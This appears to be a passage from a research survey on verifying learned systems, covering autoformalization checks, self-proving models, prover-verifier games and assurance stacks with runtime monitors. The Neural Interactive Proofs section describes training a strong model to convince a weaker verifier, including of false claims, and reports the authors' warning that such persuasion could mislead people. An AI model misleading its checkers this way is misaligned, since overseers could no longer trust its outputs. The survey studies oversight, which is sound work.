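Repeating the translation reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in Amazon's test. Repetition catches errors that vary between attempts, but not those that all the attempts share. It also applies only to the answer, so it does not check the rules. If the first step had left the park's credits out of the rules, all three translations of "no, $35.40 is not enough" would still agree, and the solver's deduction would be valid but its conclusion wrong, because the policy was incomplete.

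Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation into logic without needing a correct version to compare it with. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the program tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. They evaluated this method on two Texas legal codes. But agreement doesn't rule out an error in the first step. Suppose a park defines seniors as people over 65, and the model writes "age ≥ 65". A faithful translation back into English gives "65 or older", which becomes "age ≥ 65" again, so the formulas match even though both are wrong.

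A concrete case, such as "a visitor aged exactly 65 pays the full price", would expose this mistake. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, the language model also generates such cases, and the solver checks that the formula agrees with them. This check would catch the mistake if the model generated that case and interpreted the policy correctly.

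*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a translator from English into temporal logic, a notation for requirements about the order of events, using a verifier's results as a reward. This should reduce the errors that a verifier can detect. But a verifier can only compare one formula with another, so it can't check whether a formula means the same thing as the English sentence.

Checking answers against formal rules requires someone to read the rules. An and colleagues tested this on Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test cases. Before human corrections, the checking service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because about two thirds of the tests had been available during the corrections, and even a checker that approved one in ten wrong answers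 would have about a 15% chance of rejecting all 18.

The corrections took several hours of work, partly because the policy itself was unclear. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't say whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. The translation had also turned a general statement, that people who miss a flight get no refund, into a rule without exceptions, although a later passage in the policy gives a refund to passengers whom the airline refused to let board. When a test question described such a passenger, the service returned the verdict "impossible" and the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers knew what to fix.

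People often make mistakes when they review formal rules, but they make far fewer when they can see what the rules do in practice. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that determine who may use which files and services in a cloud system. On the hardest part of a task about reviewing changes to such policies, people were right 39 per cent of the time without a readable summary of what the policy allows, and 93 per cent of the time with one. A language model writes the summary, and the tool counts how many requests the summary describes correctly. If the match is too poor, the tool uses a formally derived version instead.

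Another option is to check output that is already formal. *LEANGUARD* does this for AI agents that call software tools. Before a tool runs, a checker with a machine-checked proof decides whether the policy permits the call. A tool call is a command with named fields, so it needs less interpretation than a paragraph of advice. The guarantee still depends on the formal policy, which people have reviewed, and on trusted information about the situation.

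### Answers that come with a proof

Tasks with an exact mathematical definition need no translation. For these, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that the answer is correct. People write the checking program and prove that it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer.

The test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, a model could answer 6 and add the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 divides the left side of the equation, so it must also divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. This proof takes a single message, but the checker may also send the model questions.

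Asking a model questions can help a checker verify its claim when a short proof is hard to find. For example, a model might claim that two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have different structures. The checker secretly picks one graph at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the model which graph it was. If the structures differ, a capable model can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the model can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

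For every input, the checker accepts any wrong answer with at most some small probability s, whichever model it is checking. How often it accepts a particular model's answers is guaranteed only on average over typical inputs. If it accepts 96 per cent of them and s is 1 per cent, at least 95 per cent of the model's answers are correct. More usefully, a person can run the checker on a single answer, which an accuracy score doesn't let them do. If the checker rejects the answer, they know they can't rely on it.

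Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of successful exchanges with the checker, or it can generate its own attempts and receive a reward whenever the checker accepts one. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. According to a third-party summary, PaperNotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the checker accepted the best version's output on 96 per cent of the divisor problems.

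*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) is aimed at tasks that nobody can define formally, such as deciding whether a program matches an English description. It replaces the handwritten checker with a neural network, the verifier, which learns what questions to put to a stronger network, the prover. The two play a game that rewards the prover when the verifier accepts a claim, whether true or false, and rewards the verifier for accepting only true claims.

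Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the two networks form a valid proof system exactly when they approximately reach a certain equilibrium of this game. In that equilibrium, the verifier chooses its strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the verifier's strategy minimises its errors on the worst possible inputs given that response. But ordinary training minimises the average error on examples and does not show whether the networks have reached the equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular pair of trained networks forms a valid proof system.

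In the main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs were correct. Half the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may be due to a weak baseline, because a later change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

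Training a model to prove its answers may make those answers worse. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses a fixed model to solve the problem and trains a second model to write a checkable argument for the first one's answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should treat their method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that it trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could also work on people. With a handwritten checker, a more persuasive model gains nothing, because the limit on wrong approvals holds for every prover. A learned verifier has no such limit unless someone proves one, and proving one brings back the problem of verifying a language model.

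## Proposals for joint work between the communities

Most of the work described so far combined two methods to solve one problem, but researchers have also tried to plan how their fields should work together. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) set out an early plan, which was first published in July 2016 for a workshop on AI safety.

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. Engineers can usually supply all three for a circuit or a device driver. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, the system contains a large network that may change as it learns, and nobody can list everything in the environment. If the network's task is to tell people from other objects, nobody has a formula for the property either.

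### Explanations for the verifier

Seshia and colleagues suggest making the system easier to model by having the learner output an explanation with each prediction, in a language that verification tools can use. The explanation would show how the prediction follows from the data and from background knowledge. Machine learning researchers worked on this idea in the 1980s under the name "explanation-based generalization". If a network's explanation were "brake, because an obstacle is less than 10 metres away", a verifier could reason about that rule instead of thousands of weights. But one would first have to establish that the network follows the rule, and the paper doesn't explain how.

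The sufficient explanations described earlier reverse this arrangement, since the verifier produces them for a person. Prophecy's neuron patterns are closer to the 2016 idea, because a pattern in a middle layer both describes what the network does and splits a difficult proof in two.

For the missing property, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the network. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down without referring to machine learning. For the environment, they recommend looking for assumptions that are enough to guarantee the property and that the system can check while it runs. In the pole-balancing example, the assumption was that the wind pushes by at most 0.5. A robot with a wind gauge could detect a stronger gust and tell its operator that the guarantee no longer holds. A weaker assumption would make the guarantee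 apply more often but may be harder to measure or explain, so designers may have to settle for a stronger one.

They doubt that anyone can prove enough about a self-driving car in advance. For such systems they recommend Simplex, a design Lui Sha described in 2001 that pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified backup.

### What the groups at Dagstuhl asked for

The Dagstuhl seminar that named the three uses of a logical rule took place in February 2025, with 38 participants. It covered verifying rules about networks, enforcing them, using them in training where labels are scarce, and explaining networks through logic. Participants split first into groups by field and then into mixed groups, and Belle and colleagues published a short summary from each group.

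The verification group criticised its own field for concentrating too much on a very specific set of properties, whose practical value may not match the work put into them. The summary doesn't name them, but local robustness is the obvious candidate. The group wanted specification languages that non-experts can use and that can cover several networks and complicated conditions on the data. It also suggested generating properties automatically.

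The group on constraints saw showing measurable improvements in real settings as a main challenge. In the ROAD-R results, for example, the penalties raised accuracy by only about a point. The group argued that constraints have other benefits, such as safer decisions, smaller models and less need for labelled data. To check these claims, it asked for artificial datasets with adjustable properties, especially to test models on data unlike their training data. It also proposed a motto for the field, "Why learn what you already know?" Reasoning shortcuts limit this approach, because a rule about pedestrians doesn't specify what a pedestrian looks like.

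The group on verification and explanation proposed that the two fields develop shared abstractions, meaning simplified descriptions of a network that a verifier can check and a person can understand. This is hard because a verifier's abstraction must cover everything the network can do, or the proof is unsound, while a person wants one that leaves out whatever doesn't matter. The merged neurons in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* made proofs faster, but no user would learn anything from them. The description "y is the distance between the two inputs" served both purposes for a network with two neurons, but the group's summary gives no example for a larger network.

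### Missing specifications in industry

In one of two seminar talks on products that need official approval, Julien Girard-Satabin described seven years of applying verification tools from the French Atomic Energy Commission in industrial projects. He said that rules for critical systems require some formal specification, but that a learned model's specification is implicit in its dataset, architecture, training objective and intended goal, none of which engineers can formalise.

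Pierre-Jean Meyer reported a similar problem on the railways. Formal methods are strongly recommended for certifying safety-related railway components, but the current methods don't carry over to learned components. He named the amount of computation and the lack of formal specifications as the main obstacles for autonomous trains. Neither published abstract mentions a learned component that has passed certification.

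Carmakers face the same difficulty under two standards, ISO 26262, which covers equipment failures, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. In a talk at a later meeting, Mitra Nasri listed ambiguous requirements, the huge number of possible inputs and rare cases as the main problems. She recommended both testing with chosen scenarios and taking measures to reduce the remaining risk.

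Outside such regulated fields, companies manage without formal methods. Chiatti and colleagues observe that commercial products usually surround a network with ordinary code that checks its inputs and outputs, and that companies can sell these products without neuro-symbolic methods. They think research could replace this improvised code with something more principled. That is a weaker reason for a company to invest than a certificate it can't get otherwise, so railways and aircraft may be better places to seek the measurable gains that the constraints group wanted.

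### Keeping trust outside the model

Nasri spoke at a March 2026 meeting in Shonan, Japan, on software that uses learned models to help control physical machines. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on the discussions. In October, fourteen researchers turned the results into a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026).

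A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers adapt to many tasks. The agenda's central advice is to surround this model with components that engineers can specify and check, and to limit what the model can do when the checks fail, so that it isn't the part everyone has to trust. The agenda calls this arrangement an assurance stack.

To illustrate the layers, suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and its camera network reports a person standing 20 metres ahead.

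- *Contract.* The camera network comes with a written statement of when its output is reliable. Here it says that in daylight, distances are correct to within 2 metres. When the conditions don't hold, the network should report "unknown".
- *Symbolic world model.* The software turns the camera's output into explicit facts, such as "pedestrian, in our lane, 20 metres ahead". Rules like "stop before any pedestrian in the lane" refer to these facts and not to pixels.
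- *Tests.* Engineers vary pedestrians, other vehicles, road shapes and weather in a simulator. If the distances turn out to be wrong by 4 metres in fog, they must change the contract.
- *Verified fallback.* A simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. This controller is simple enough to prove correct for a model of the car.
- *Runtime monitor.* Every half second, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the car in time if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check.

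The monitor leaves the learned controller in control only if the measured distance is at least 17 metres, which allows 10 metres to stop, 5 that the car covers before the next check, and 2 for measurement error. At a reading of 20 metres, the learned controller stays in control. If it doesn't slow the car and the next reading is 15 metres, the fallback takes over. The true distance is then at least 13 metres, so the car stops with at least 3 metres to spare.

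Like the shields in reinforcement learning, this argument holds for any learned controller. Engineers can also replace the camera network without repeating every proof if the new network meets the same contract, an advantage the dosing proof shared.

The design fails if the camera network misses the pedestrian. The world model then shows an empty road, the monitor detects no problem, and every proof remains valid. Zheng and colleagues give this example and count the problem among their four main challenges. They want each fact in the world model to carry its uncertainty and origin, so that later components can adjust how much they rely on it. For instance, if a radar detected an object that the camera missed, the monitor could hand control to the fallback. But they list consistency between sensors as an open problem, and comparing sensors can't help when both miss the same person.

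The fallback has limits too. Sudden braking is dangerous when a lorry is close behind, so a proof that covers only the road ahead isn't enough to show that braking is safe. The agenda requires the controller to be safe only within a stated range of conditions, and someone has to make sure that the car stays within them.

The other challenges Zheng and colleagues name are writing the specifications, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping a certificate valid after the model or its surroundings change. They warn against merging a proof, a failure rate from a simulator and a record of emergency stops into one confidence score, because each supports a safety claim in a different way. In the example, the 2 metres come from tests and the 10 metres from a calculation about the car. If the camera's error grows in a new city, the proof about braking still holds, but the limit of 17 metres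 is no longer safe.

Language models support this plan by proposing specifications and tests that other programs check. In TARGET, a tool that Xi Zheng built with another group of researchers, a language model translates traffic regulations into a small formal language. The tool checks the result and then builds driving scenarios from it. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including their sketches of the road. The two tools produce different tests because regulations describe how a car should behave, while accident reports show how it can fail. Neither tool's checks remove the translation problem from the previous section, because a well-formed rule can still misstate the law.

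### Four scales for neuro-symbolic systems

The Shonan agenda recommends one design, whereas Chiatti and colleagues offer a way to compare many. Their RAIL principles, published in August 2026 after another Dagstuhl seminar, place a system on four scales:

- *Reasoning* runs from implicit pattern matching to formal logic.
- *Assurances* runs from networks trained without requirements to networks that meet them by design.
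- *Interfacing* runs from internal numbers that nobody can read to symbols with exact meanings, and covers communication in both directions between people and the system.
- *Learning* runs from fixed knowledge, through learning from data alone, to systems that also revise their own rules.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows why separate scales are useful. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a theorem prover, so its reasoning is explicit and Lean checks every result. People can give it new lemmas, intermediate results that may help with a proof, but it can't explain why it tried a particular lemma. Communication therefore works much better from people to the system than from the system to people. A single score for "trustworthiness" would hide this combination of a strong guarantee and a weak explanation.

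The assurance scale is less clear. Chiatti and colleagues place layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability in the middle, next to constraint losses. Yet they cite CCN+, another constraint layer, as an example of enforcement by design, which is at the top of the scale. Both kinds of layer guarantee that outputs satisfy their rules for every input, which a constraint loss does not. The scale also doesn't account for how much a rule matters. A layer that prevents the output "red and green" would rank above a network checked by a verifier after training, even if the verifier had proved that every dose the network outputs is safe.

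Chiatti and colleagues say their treatment is only qualitative and a practical tool would need formal definitions and measurements. Until those exist, two engineers could reasonably place the same system in different positions.

### Prove the model or assure the system

Taylor Johnson, who leads the group behind the verifier NNV3, proposed at Shonan that the field instead prioritise a grand challenge to verify a realistic foundation model, such as ChatGPT. He suggested small open language models as more practical first targets, including SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (one billion). Verifiers can now analyse some networks with about 100 million parameters, and companies are turning to smaller, specialised models. He also thinks the challenge would force researchers to work on language and robotics instead of more image classifiers.

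The opposing argument is that a general-purpose model is too large to verify and too open-ended to specify. Zheng and colleagues add that a proof about a model is useful only if it supports a claim about the car or aircraft that contains it. Johnson co-authored their agenda, which still includes verifying general-purpose models as a distant goal, so the dispute is largely about what to do first.

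Johnson's first target, SmolLM2, is further off than its number of parameters suggests. It is about the size of the image classifier VGG-16, but it is a transformer, and verifiers still leave many questions unresolved on transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson record the more modest target of verifying small "guardrail" models that filter what a larger model receives or produces, which many at the meeting considered realistic.

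Assuring the system still requires knowing something about the model. The proof about the car holds only if the distances are correct to within 2 metres, just as the proof about the patient held only if the network obeyed the dosing rule. Nobody can prove the claim about distances for all real pedestrians, so it remains an assumption that engineers support with tests. The system approach helps by making this assumption explicit, but the car's safety still depends on it.

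### Constrain training or check afterwards

Adding rules to training is useful because people can easily state many of them and because they help where labelled data are scarce. It does not guarantee that the model will follow the rules, however. Training minimises a combination of prediction errors and rule violations, so the trained model can still break some rules if doing so improves its predictions. Belle and colleagues call guaranteed compliance an important open problem.

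Zsolt Zombori's talk at Dagstuhl described another weakness, which is that training can be biased between the answers a rule allows. Suppose a rule says only that an image shows a car or a van, and the network gives "car" a probability of 0.3, "van" 0.2 and everything else 0.5. A common loss is −ln(0.3 + 0.2). With this loss, training pushes up each allowed class's score in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes "car" one and a half times as hard as "van". An accidental lead at the start of training therefore tends to grow, even if the image shows a van. Zombori and colleagues designed a loss that lets training explore the allowed answers without this bias.

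Verifying a network after training gives a definite answer if the verifier finishes, and an outside party can do it without retraining the network. But finding a counterexample doesn't repair the network, and a network trained without verification in mind may be too hard to analyse.

The mixed group on constrained training and verification concluded that the two methods depend on each other. Constraints during training can produce simpler networks that are easier to verify, and verification confirms that the trained networks satisfy the constraints. The dosing controller already combined the two methods. The group was less sure how to make networks easier to verify without reducing their performance, or how to encode relational constraints, a task it called notoriously difficult.

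### Can a formula explain a network?

The group on explanation, expressiveness and constraints argued that logical formulas can be difficult to use as direct explanations. It based this on negative results in expressiveness research, the study of which functions a type of network can compute and which logical formulas describe the same functions. The group doesn't identify these results in its summary.

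At the same seminar, David Tena Cucala gave a more positive picture for graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. He described two restricted kinds that compute exactly the same results as sets of rules in Datalog, a simple logical language, or in an extension of it. An example of a Datalog rule is "if a flagged account pays account x, flag x". One kind is monotonic, which roughly means that adding facts to the input never removes a conclusion.

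In many useful networks, adding a fact to the input can remove a conclusion. For example, if a network flags every account that receives more payments than it makes, adding one outgoing payment can remove a flag. In basic Datalog, a new fact can never remove a conclusion, so no set of basic Datalog rules can reproduce this network.

Verifiers such as Marabou already translate a whole ReLU network of fixed size into a formula, but the formula is no easier to read than the weights. A useful explanation has to be much shorter, so it usually covers only part of the network's behaviour.

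The group saw more promise in this partial approach, in which researchers use logical constraints to describe what happens inside a network, such as which neurons are active together on certain images. Prophecy's patterns and the rules about "metallic" and "hairy" are constraints of this kind. Pablo Barceló's talk suggested another use of logic, a query language in which people ask specific questions about a model, much as they would query a database. A bank could ask whether changing only an applicant's age would ever reverse a decision, and get an answer without needing a formula for the whole model.

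### What has followed

Belle and colleagues hoped that the 2025 seminar would lead to new benchmarks, and at least one now fits a request made there. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, two of whom attended, designed artificial tasks that let researchers adjust the number and difficulty of the rules, but these tasks don't test gains in real settings. The rsbench tasks, which measure whether a model has learned the intended concepts, had already appeared in 2024.

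VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in one specification, which is also a step in the direction the Dagstuhl group wanted for verification tools. Two annual competitions provide shared tests, one for networks on their own and the other, ARCH-COMP, for networks that control a physical system. Neither yet covers contracts, the translation of camera images into symbolic facts, or the moment when a fallback takes control. Zheng and colleagues describe extending the competitions to these three areas as future research.

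Some working systems implement parts of the assurance stack. NeuroSymLand helps drones choose a landing site by turning camera images into facts with probabilities and applying safety rules to them. RusTReach navigates with a learned policy and, while the vehicle moves, calculates where it could go next. Zheng and colleagues report no system that combines all the layers. They give an order for the remaining work but no dates.

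A Dagstuhl seminar in September 2024 brought AI, verification and robotics researchers together to identify open problems in reliable autonomy. Another Dagstuhl meeting, *Advancing Testability and Verifiability of CPS with Neurosymbolic and Large Language Models*, is planned for 11–16 October 2026. Its organisers include Xi Zheng and Ruzica Piskac from the Shonan meeting and Armando Solar-Lezama from the 2025 seminar. The programme includes extracting specifications from natural language and monitoring systems while they run, and one aim is to produce another shared research roadmap.
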